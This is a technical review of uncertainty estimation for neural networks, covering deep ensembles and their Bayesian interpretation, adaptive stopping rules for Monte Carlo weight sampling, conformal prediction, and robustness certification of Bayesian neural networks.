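They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone. The results therefore do not show whether the draws disagree more where the network lacks data. On drawings, tattoos and other unusual images, accuracy dropped sharply for all the methods, while the entropy rose only slightly.

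Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed adding randomness to a network without removing any part of it. Each unit normally passes its input through a fixed curve, the activation function. In their version, each unit uses either the usual curve or an alternative, chosen at random with equal probability, during both training and use. The weights stay the same from run to run, and the variance of the outputs over five runs serves as the uncertainty estimate.

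They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well this variance separates familiar images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.92 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.84 for Monte Carlo dropout. All three methods had classification accuracies within about a percentage point of each other. On a harder set of photographs, the method again detected unfamiliar images best, but its classification accuracy was 66.9%, below the ensemble's 70.5%. With aerial road images from another collection, its AUROC was only 0.57, and no method did much better than chance.

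Sarhangzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the random choices represent a posterior or split the variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In a small demonstration on noisy data, the variance grew both outside the range of the training data and in the noisiest part of that range. The variance apparently reflects both kinds of uncertainty, so a large value does not imply that more training data would help.

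### Deep ensembles and the dispute over what they are

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually about five, that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. The ensemble averages their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. Both formulas for splitting the uncertainty apply to an ensemble, with its members in place of weight draws.

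The usual explanation for its success is that separate training runs reach different peaks of the posterior, while mean-field inference, SWAG and dropout stay around one. This may be too simple. A single chain of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet the chains run by Izmailov and colleagues produced varied predictions, so connected regions of the posterior must contain quite different networks.

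Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble approximates the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that it does, by replacing the posterior with equal point masses at several of its peaks. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) accepts that description but points out that peaks are not samples, because sampling selects a region in proportion to its probability, whereas training always ends at a peak, however narrow. Ensemble members do follow the posterior for linear models, but not for standard neural networks. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) adds that in practice it is hard to judge whether the approximation is reliable.

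Izmailov and colleagues could judge it in one case, by comparing predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the test images.

| Method | Same top class as the reference | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
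| Best stochastic-gradient version | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble came closer to the posterior than mean-field inference did, even though mean-field inference minimizes a distance to the posterior and the ensemble was not designed to follow it. This is the best evidence for the Bayesian reading, but it comes from one small image task and an ensemble of 50 networks instead of the usual five. Being closer to the posterior also doesn't always make predictions more accurate, since the ensemble was more accurate than the reference on corrupted images.

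*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) gives a more formal argument. It fits the prior to the data by maximizing the evidence, which is the average likelihood under the prior. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the best prior puts all its probability on weights with the highest possible likelihood. Because those weights all have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum is one such posterior, and averaging its members' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

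The proof is correct, but it establishes little about uncertainty. Any distribution over the best-fitting weights satisfies it, including one that puts all the probability on a single network. An ordinary network with no spread is therefore just as Bayesian in this sense, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the disagreement among five ensemble members has the right size. The prior also comes from the same data it is supposed to precede. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) instead derives ensembles and variational inference from one optimization problem over probability distributions, which explains how the methods are related but does not make them equivalent.

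Other researchers modify ensembles to better fit the Bayesian interpretation. Anchored ensembles pull each member towards its own random draw from the prior, so the members approximate samples from the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) builds a small distribution around each trained member, much as MultiSWAG does. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combines ensembles with random switching methods such as dropout, and reports predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than ordinary ensembles produce. Researchers still disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. In 2026, *Flowing with Confidence* describes them as approximating the posterior, while Müller and colleagues call them non-Bayesian.

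The disagreement affects how one counts draws. If the five members are the whole model, the ensemble is a larger deterministic network, and its average has no sampling error. If they stand for all the networks that training could have produced, they are a sample of five. For an input on which half of those networks would give 0.05 and half 0.95, the average of five has a typical error of 0.2, and in about 6% of such ensembles all five members would give the same output.

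## Deciding how many weight draws a prediction needs

The user must decide how many weight draws to take from a posterior, which can supply any number. Most users fix one number for all inputs. Monte Carlo dropout often takes dozens of passes per input, as Pim and Pryer (2026) note in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses 50. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 and reports no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) tries 10 to 100 passes to find where the average uncertainty hardly changes.

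The number of draws that suits the average input may not suit a particular one. If half the draws give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average of 50 draws has a typical error of 0.06, but if every draw gives about 0.99, the average has almost no error after five. The estimated variance of the draws also has a sampling error. For outputs that roughly follow a normal distribution, the formulas of Pim and Pryer give this estimate a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$ after $T$ draws, which is 20% for 50 draws and 10% for 200.

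When the draws come from a Markov chain, each one takes a lot of computation, and the user normally collects a single set for the whole model. In *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026) start one chain from each member of a deep ensemble. For each new draw, they divide the probability it gives a held-out set of labels by the probability a baseline gives them, and they multiply these ratios together. They stop sampling when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. If the draws are no better than the baseline on average, this rarely happens, because the product behaves like a bettor's wealth in a fair or unfavorable game.

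With 16 chains, an image classifier of 22 million weights, and the chain's first draw as the baseline, this rule needed about 10 draws per chain instead of 100. The average log score on test images was −0.795, compared with −0.759 for all 1,600 draws and −0.905 for the plain ensemble. In a test on income data, the chains never clearly beat the ensemble, so the rule kept no draws. The theory requires independent draws, but successive draws from a chain are dependent. When the rule stops, we know only that the draws improve on the baseline, not how accurate the average is for any single input.

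### Stopping when the variance settles

Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction*, let the number of dropout passes differ between inputs. After each pass, their rule recalculates the variance of every class's probability. It stops once no variance has changed by more than a threshold $\delta$ for $P$ passes in a row, or after $K$ passes. With $\delta = 0.0005$, $P = 10$ and $K = 1{,}000$, CIFAR-10 images took 500 passes on average, and the time per image fell from 35.5 to 18.0 seconds.

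A variance estimate that has stopped changing is not necessarily accurate. If $V_n$ is the variance of the first $n$ outputs and $\bar x_n$ their average, the next output changes the variance by

$$V_n - V_{n-1} = \frac1n\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,(x_n-\bar x_{n-1})^2 - V_{n-1}\right].$$

For probabilities, the bracket lies between −0.25 and 1, so the change cannot exceed $1/n$. The change shrinks because each new pass is a smaller share of the total, so the settings largely determine the number of passes. With $P = 100$, the rule cannot stop before pass 101. On average, it stopped after 103 passes at $\delta = 0.1$ and after 673 at $\delta = 0.001$.

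The rule can also stop early on an input where the classes are tied. Suppose 50 draws have given a class a probability of 0.05 and 50 have given it 0.95. Another draw of either value will be 0.45 from the average, like the others, so the variance will change by less than 0.0001. A change this small counts towards stopping, although we still cannot tell from the draws whether the class's average probability is above or below one half. Bethell and colleagues sketch a proof that the rule stops once the estimate stays close enough to its limit, but this does not show that the estimate is close to its limit whenever the rule stops.

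Their method then applies conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how such sets contain the true label with a probability the user chooses, whatever the model. The user scores a number of labelled calibration examples, and the score is high when the model ranks the true label low. For 95% coverage, the cutoff is roughly the score that 95% of the examples fall below, and the set for a new input contains the labels that score below the cutoff. The guarantee holds on average over inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a group of difficult inputs. It also requires that new inputs resemble the calibration examples and that both are scored in the same way.

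The published algorithm does not meet that last condition. It calculates the calibration scores from the plain network but scores new inputs with the dropout average, so the usual theorem does not apply. In experiments by Bethell and colleagues on five image datasets, the sets still missed the true label only 0.3% to 4.0% of the time, below the 5% target. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) avoids the mismatch by calibrating intervals taken from the dropout distribution.

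A correct conformal step is not evidence that the rule used enough passes. If the rule always stopped after two passes, for both calibration examples and new inputs, the sets would still have the promised coverage, though they would probably be larger.

### Stopping when the decision is clear

The user often needs only the most probable class. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (Inoue, 2017) averages the predictions of several networks and stops when the leading class's confidence interval lies entirely above that of all the other classes combined. This rule is closer to what the user needs than waiting for the variance to settle. But it recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after each prediction, which raises the probability of a false stop above the stated error level.

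*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) uses a confidence sequence instead. For an input $x$, let $\mu_c$ be the posterior predictive mean of class $c$. After $t$ weight draws, the estimate of $\mu_c$ is $\hat\mu_{t,c}$, and the confidence sequence gives an interval $[L_{t,c},\,U_{t,c}]$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the intervals contain $\mu_c$ for all classes $c$ and all $t$ simultaneously.

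When to stop drawing weights depends on what the prediction is for. Suppose the current estimates are 0.62 for "cat" (interval 0.55–0.70), 0.28 for "dog" (0.20–0.35) and 0.10 for "fox" (0.05–0.15).

| What the user needs | Stop when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The leading class | The leader's lower bound is above every other upper bound | Stop, because 0.55 is above 0.35 |
| Every class probability to within $\varepsilon$ | No bound is further than $\varepsilon$ from its estimate | Continue if $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because the largest distance is 0.08 |
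| Whether any class reaches a threshold $q$ | Some lower bound reaches $q$, or all upper bounds are below it | For $q = 0.9$, stop and answer no; for $q = 0.6$, continue |

The proof for the leading class is short. Let $\hat c$ be the class with the highest estimate when sampling stops at time $\tau$. If all the intervals contain their true averages, then for every other class $c$

$$\mu_{\hat c} \;\ge\; L_{\tau,\hat c} \;>\; U_{\tau,c} \;\ge\; \mu_c.$$

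The first and last inequalities hold because the intervals are correct, and the middle one is the stopping condition, so $\hat c$ has the highest average probability. The intervals are all correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no matter when sampling stops.

Denoodt and Hess compute their intervals with a betting method for several averages at once, taken from *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (Denoodt, Hess and colleagues, 2026). The method pools the evidence from all classes, and its intervals are never wider than those from a Bonferroni correction. Denoodt and Hess can narrow the intervals further because the class probabilities add up to one. For example, if "dog" and "fox" have lower bounds of 0.20 and 0.05, the probability of "cat" cannot be above 0.75.

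If two classes have exactly the same average, no number of draws will separate them, so the procedure needs a cap on draws. A user who reaches the cap without a decision should abstain. In their experiments, Denoodt and Hess instead return the class with the highest average so far and mark it as unresolved, and this prediction has no guarantee.

The first simulation used 500 inputs, three classes and a cap of 400 weight draws per input. About two thirds of the inputs had a clear leading class with an average of 0.75. For the rest, the top two classes averaged 0.46 and 0.44. One easy input needed 13 draws. About a fifth of all inputs were still unresolved at the cap, though the leading class at that point was correct for every one of them.

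### The test on CIFAR-100

The main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Denoodt and Hess applied a Laplace approximation to all its trained weights, treating them as independent. They tested 1,000 images at $\alpha = 0.05$ with a cap of 200 draws. To save time, they checked the stopping condition at only eight points, the first after 16 draws. Since nobody can calculate the true averages, they compared each result with the leading class in a separate average of 1,000 draws.

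| Draws per image | Same class as the reference | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 30, fixed | 98.4% | 0.125 s |
| 48.6 on average, adaptive | 99.8% | 0.253 s |
| 136, fixed | 99.8% | 0.566 s |
| 200, fixed | 99.8% | 0.813 s |

The adaptive rule resolved 89.9% of the images, and its predictions for all of them matched the reference. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the guarantee would have allowed about 45 errors among these 899 images, so the intervals seem quite conservative. The resolved images took about 32 draws each on average, while the 101 unresolved images took 200 each, which was about 42% of all draws in the experiment.

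The smallest fixed number of draws that gave the same agreement was 136, nearly three times the adaptive average. The adaptive method is only 2.2 times as fast, however, because updating the intervals takes 0.055 seconds per image. But Denoodt and Hess could find 136 only by comparing results with the reference, which an ordinary user does not have.

A fixed 30 draws took half as long as the adaptive rule, but gave a different class from the reference on 16 images, compared with two for the adaptive rule. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the adaptive rule also gives the user a guarantee for each resolved image and a list of the images where the leading class is still in doubt.

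### Why spread alone does not set the number

Take an input with two classes. Let $v$ be the variance of the leading class's probability across weight draws, which is the epistemic variance, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two average probabilities. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed the one-dimensional intervals that the method builds on, and these adapt to the variance. When the variance is the main obstacle, separating the classes takes roughly

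$$n \approx 8\ln(1/\alpha)\,\frac{v}{\Delta^2}$$

draws, or $24\,v/\Delta^2$ at $\alpha = 0.05$. An input with a variance of 0.04 and a gap of 0.4 has a ratio $v/\Delta^2$ of 0.25. So does an input with a variance of 0.0001 and a gap of 0.02. By this formula both need about six draws, although the outputs are widely spread on the first input and nearly identical on the second.

In practice the second input needs many more draws, because the intervals assume only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose every draw has given the leading class 0.51. Some rare weights might still give it 0, and if about 2% of draws did so, the true average would be 0.5. Ruling this out at 95% confidence takes 151 draws by the zero-failure formula. The method needs at least about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\ln(1+\Delta)$ draws even if every draw gives the same output. For a small gap at 95% confidence, this is close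 to $3/\Delta$.

The next table combines both effects for inputs on which half the draws give one value and half give another. It assumes a bettor who knows these values and bets optimally at $\alpha = 0.05$, so a real rule would need more draws.

| Probability of the leading class | Variance | Gap | Variance / gap² | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 or 0.69 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.0006 | 9 |
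| 0.90 or 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.52 or 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 153 |
| 0.74 or 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 6.25 | 147 |
| 0.71 or 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 100 | 2,394 |

The third and fourth inputs take about the same number of draws, although the variance of one is 400 times that of the other. With a gap of 0.4, the same difference in variance adds only one draw. A large epistemic variance therefore requires many draws only if the gap is also small. If a user needs every probability to within $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon$ replaces the gap in the calculation.

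*BARS* (2026) addresses the same problem for repeated answers from a language model. It compares the leading answer's margin with an interval whose width depends on the estimated variance. In a vote between two answers, the vote share determines the variance, so the margin alone determines how many draws are needed. Weight draws return probabilities, which can vary a little or a lot for the same margin, so the number of draws needed also depends on their variance.

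Using a separate interval for each class may also take more draws than necessary. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies how to find the most common outcome from a series of votes. It proves, for several common kinds of bound, that comparing the leading outcome directly with each rival never takes more draws than comparing separate intervals. The proof covers votes, not probabilities, but direct comparison might also reduce the number of weight draws.

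### Agreement with the posterior average

When the rule of Denoodt and Hess stops, it guarantees that the returned class has the highest average probability under the chosen posterior, but that class may still be wrong. The trained ResNet-18 classifies 79.26% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If the posterior average is about as accurate, it misclassifies roughly 207 of the 1,000 images. Even if these included all 101 unresolved images, more than 100 resolved images would have a certified but wrong class.

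More draws cannot correct these errors. Majority voting among a language model's answers has the same limitation. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), its error rate falls exponentially with the number of votes only if the correct answer is the most probable one.

Inoue found much the same with separately trained networks. One network misclassified 43 of the 5,000 ImageNet images, a tenth of the total, on which it was most confident. A second network, trained identically except for the random numbers used, made the same mistake on all 43, so averaging the two could not help. Any rule that stops when predictions agree would have stopped early on these images. Inoue suggests that both networks had missed the same part of the true boundary between classes, either because their design could not represent it or because the training data did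 not show it.

### A narrow posterior stops sooner

The number of draws also depends on how wide the posterior is, and the designer partly chooses that width. In the Laplace approximation that Denoodt and Hess use, each weight has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{g_i+\lambda}},$$

where $g_i$ is the curvature of the fit for that weight and $\lambda$ is the prior precision. A large $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to their fitted values. They set it to 300,000, so no weight has a standard deviation above 0.0018, however little the training data constrain it.

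They chose this value because it gave the best predictions on 1,000 held-out images. This is sensible for prediction, but it does not measure how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) reports that weights sampled from a Laplace approximation usually predict poorly, because the approximation's bell shape can put probability on weights that fit the data badly. It also describes tuning the prior precision afterwards as crucial in practice but not theoretically justified. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020), predictions from sampled weights failed completely even when the approximation treated the weights as independent. The tuning probably favours a very narrow posterior because the draws then stay close to a network that predicts well.

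Narrowing the posterior makes the stopping rule finish sooner. For the input in the table whose draws give 0.74 or 0.34, the rule needs about 147 draws. If every weight's standard deviation becomes ten times smaller, the outputs move closer together by about the same factor, to 0.56 and 0.52. The average and the gap stay the same, but the rule now needs only 39 draws, even though the training data have not changed and the network has not learned anything. With a standard deviation of zero, every draw would be the same network, and the rule would certify its answer after 39 identical runs.

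A user who sees only the number of draws could mistake this for an easy input. Denoodt and Hess's experiment leaves the same ambiguity because they tested only one prior precision. They also do not report how often the original network, run once with its fitted weights, predicts the same class as the reference. If it nearly always does, most of the sampling confirmed what one run would have shown.

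A low dropout rate also narrows the spread, which would make sampling stop early. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* fits the rate for each layer during training instead of setting it by hand.

Choosing the prior precision from the training data instead of held-out predictions does not remove the arbitrariness. The ReLU activation passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that the usual method, which maximizes the evidence, can select a different prior precision after such a change. In the paper's simplest model, $f(x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, with the strength of the data set to 1, the selected precision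 is 0.41 for $a = c = 1$ and 0.01 for $a = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, even though the function is the same.

Pal and Rai solve this by first converting the network to a standard form in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are in a fixed balance. Without this step, two copies of a network that give identical predictions can have posteriors of different widths, so the same stopping rule can require different numbers of draws on the same image.

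## Certifying a Bayesian network over a region of inputs

Denoodt and Hess's stopping rule certifies the leading class for one exact image, so the certificate no longer applies if someone changes a few pixels. Randomized smoothing covers every image within a given radius of the original, and a Bayesian network that has to withstand tampering needs the same kind of guarantee.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) shows that Bayesian networks are not inherently robust to tampering with their inputs. Fairly simple attacks changed the averaged prediction, even for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and also defeated detectors that use the network's uncertainty to flag altered images. The paper attributes earlier claims of inherent robustness to conceptual and experimental errors.

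Certifying a region is harder for a Bayesian network than for an ordinary one. When the weights are fixed, only the input varies, and a network with ReLU activations consists of linear pieces that a solver can work through. In a Bayesian network, the weights vary too. Each layer multiplies them by the varying outputs of the previous layer, so after three layers the output contains products of three weights and an input. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) points out that the exact solvers for ordinary networks cannot handle such products directly.

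### Two meanings of robustness

Let $T$ be the region, for example all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, and let $S$ be the set of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties. Probabilistic robustness is the share of networks in the posterior that are safe over the whole region:

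$$P_{\text{safe}} = P_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\big(f^w(x)\in S \text{ for all } x\in T\big).$$

Decision robustness concerns the posterior predictive mean. It holds if the decision based on this average is acceptable for every $x$ in $T$.

Suppose the posterior contains three equally likely networks and the region contains three altered images. There are two classes, and the table shows the probability of the correct one.

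| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Right on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| Network B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | No |
| Network C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | No |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Yes |

Probabilistic robustness is zero here because an attacker who knows which network is running can always find an image in the region that fools it. The decision based on the networks' average prediction is still robust, because no image in the region fools that average.

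The decision can also be wrong when most of the networks are robust. Suppose 80% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.55 everywhere in the region, and the other 20% give it 0.05 on one image. The average for that image is 0.45, so the decision is wrong even though probabilistic robustness is 80%. A tester should therefore certify decision robustness if the system uses the averaged prediction, and probabilistic robustness if it draws and runs a single network.

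### Verifying one drawn network at a time

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the share $p$ of unsafe networks by sampling. Once someone has drawn a set of weights, the result is an ordinary network, and an existing verifier can check it over the whole region. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
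2. Run the verifier on that network. Count the network as unsafe if some input in the region changes the output too much.
3. Update the estimate of $p$ and compute an ordinary confidence interval $[a,b]$ for it.
4. Recalculate how many networks are needed, and stop if that many have been drawn.

The user chooses an error $\theta$ and accepts a chance $\gamma$ that the estimate is further than $\theta$ from $p$. The Chernoff bound, here the same as a two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, requires

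$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

networks, whatever the value of $p$. The Massart bound uses the interval from step 3. If its upper end $b$ is below one half, the requirement is

$$n > \frac{2}{9\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\,\,(3b+\theta)\big(3(1-b)-\theta\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the part of $\gamma$ set aside for the chance that the interval misses $p$. A similar formula applies when the lower end is above one half. The procedure uses whichever bound is smaller.

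Cardelli and colleagues set $\theta=\gamma=0.075$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The Chernoff bound then requires 292 networks, and the Massart bound at most 171 if $b$ is 0.1 or less. With a Clopper–Pearson interval in step 3, sampling stops after 94 networks if all of them are safe. They allow a large error because each sample requires a full verification. Reducing $\theta$ to 0.01 would raise the Chernoff bound to 16,418 networks.

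A user who needs only a limit on $p$ can draw fewer samples. If the user decides beforehand to draw 34 networks and all of them are safe, the zero-failure formula shows that fewer than 7.5% of networks are unsafe, with the same 7.5% chance of error.

The stopping rule recomputes an ordinary interval after every draw, so the chance that the final interval misses $p$ can exceed $\alpha$. A confidence sequence would avoid this if sampling continued until the whole interval lay within $\theta$ of the estimate.

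The experiments also show how much the verifier limits the method. Cardelli and colleagues used a verifier that covers every input in the region for a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. It scaled so poorly that they let only a small patch of each image change. For whole images, and for a traffic-sign network with 4.3 million weights, they instead ran standard attacks on each sampled network. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, so these results describe robustness only to the attacks tested. The reported average of 120 seconds per image comes from the attack tests on handwritten digits.

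Cardelli and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the posterior. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, the share of safe networks fell gradually as the region grew or the permitted change in output shrank. With Monte Carlo dropout, it fell abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The dropout networks behaved almost like a single deterministic network, even though each draw switched off half the hidden units. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates how uncertain the weights are. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws may not represent the posterior well either, since the chain took only five small steps per draw, compared with 70,248 in the reference study by Izmailov and colleagues.

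As with a narrow Laplace approximation, sampling can stop sooner when the draws vary less. It stops after about a hundred networks when nearly all are safe, compared with 292 when half are safe.

To test whether the predicted label changes, Cardelli and colleagues also draw the original image's label at random from the network's class probabilities. An image on which every network gives two classes 0.5 each then often counts as unsafe, even though the networks agree. This test therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Measuring the change in class probabilities instead, as in the patch experiment, leaves only epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the weights.

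### Covering the posterior with boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues avoid statistical error by checking whole sets of networks at once. They draw weights from the posterior and build a box (a range for every weight) around them. Interval bound propagation then calculates a range for each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, if a weight lies between −1 and 2 and its input between −3 and 1, their product lies between −6 and 3. Adding the ranges of these products and applying the activation function gives the ranges for the next layer. A slower variant uses linear functions as bounds and usually gives tighter results.

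If the final range lies inside $S$, every network in the box is safe for every input in the region. The total posterior probability of the safe boxes, which must not overlap, is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. With independent normal weights, the probability of a box is a simple product,

$$P(\text{box})=\prod_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

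where $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the ends of the range for weight $j$. Boxes in which every network is unsafe give an upper bound in the same way.

For decision robustness, the method takes the lowest probability of the right class in each box, weights it by the box's posterior probability, and adds the results, counting everything outside the boxes as zero. The boxes need not be safe. If they hold 90% of the posterior and every network in them gives the right class a probability of at least 0.7 throughout the region, the average probability of the right class is at least 0.63 there.

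Here the draws determine only where the boxes are placed. Unlucky draws can make the bound weak but never false, so the result holds with certainty for the chosen posterior. More draws can improve the bound, but the bound may still not approach the true value, because the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones.

The main difficulty is the number of weights. A normal variable lies within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time, but 1,000 independent normal weights are all within that range only about 7% of the time. Batten and colleagues explain that the share of the posterior covered by boxes of a fixed width shrinks exponentially with the number of weights, and that making up for this would take exponentially many boxes.

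Wicker and colleagues nonetheless report good results for 40 networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, each with about 5,000 weights. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and certified that $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98 in 74% of them and below 0.05 in 21%. Computing both bounds took about half a second per region. In a coarser test, the bounds on the averaged class probability differed by 0.08 on average.

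The largest network tested had 471,000 weights and distinguished two kinds of traffic sign. The certification method certified that 54% of 250 images would be correctly classified even if each pixel changed by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, and took 34 seconds per image. This required special training that reduced accuracy from 98% to 72%. With ordinary training, the method could not certify any of the images.

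However, the published settings are inconsistent with these results. The collision-avoidance tests use five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the drawn weights. For 5,000 independent normal weights, by the product formula, five such boxes contain less than $10^{-26}$ of the posterior in total, so they cannot support a lower bound of 0.98. The image tests use similar boxes and many more weights. Batten and colleagues found an error in how the code for the 2020 version of the method calculates the safe share. It is unclear whether the same error affects the 2023 results, but anyone relying on those results should recompute them first.

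The problem does not arise when the posterior is represented by a finite set of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws. Each box then shrinks to a single point with a known probability, and computing the bounds takes only 0.07 seconds. But the certificate covers only the drawn networks, so it does not account for the sampling error in using them to approximate the posterior.

Batten and colleagues make better use of each draw by starting with a small box around the drawn weights, verifying it, and widening it by a fixed step until verification fails. A second version uses the network's gradient to widen the box further in directions that seem safe. The table shows the average certified share of safe networks when each method has the same limit on bound propagations per image. The figures for fixed boxes use the corrected code.

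| Network | Largest change per pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 units | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 units | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

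Growing the boxes helps, but the certified share still falls to zero for the largest digit network. The CIFAR-10 test keeps the input fixed, so the bound covers only variation in the weights, which are random only in the last three layers.

The digit networks from earlier work also have very narrow posteriors, with a standard deviation of about 0.00001 per weight, so certifying one is much like certifying a deterministic network. Batten and colleagues therefore trained two networks with standard deviations about 100 times larger, including the one with two layers of 50 units.

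### Averaging one layer at a time

Bounds computed over a box of weights must hold for the worst combination in the box, however unlikely. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and each weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If each weight can be anywhere within three standard deviations of its mean, the sum can be anywhere from −30 to 30, although its average over the posterior is 0.

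Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, use this to certify decision robustness. They work backwards from the output and average over the weights of one layer at a time. Let $z$ be the output of a layer, $\phi$ the activation function, $h$ the final softmax and $W_k$ the weights that follow layer $k$. Leaving out the constant terms, the calculation is

$$V_K(z)=E\big[h(W_K z)\big],\qquad V_{k-1}(z)=E\big[V_k(\phi(W_{k-1}z))\big].$$

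The last function calculated, $V_0(x)$, is the posterior predictive mean for input $x$, because the weights of different layers are independent under the approximate posterior.

Each step is manageable because, for a given $z$, the input to a unit is normal with a known mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. After a ReLU activation, its average is

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac ms\right)+\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/(2s^2)}.$$

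The functions $V_k$ become too complicated to track exactly, so the method bounds each one above and below with piecewise linear functions. Each layer loosens the bounds somewhat, but they cover the whole normal distribution, including its tails.

Adams and colleagues compare their method with the one in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021). The older method splits verification into one optimization problem per layer, and it raised the certified accuracy of a Bayesian digit classifier under attack from 60.2% to 74.6%. But it assumes that every layer's output is bounded, which normally distributed weights do not guarantee, so in practice the user cuts off the tails of the distribution. For a network with two layers of 48 units, if the tails are cut at three standard deviations, the certificate covers only about 0.1% of the posterior.

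The next table shows the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the average prediction for a robot arm's movement. A smaller distance is better.

| Network | Largest change per input | Adams and colleagues | Berrada and colleagues, tails cut at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 512 units | 0.01 | 0.041 | 6.0 |
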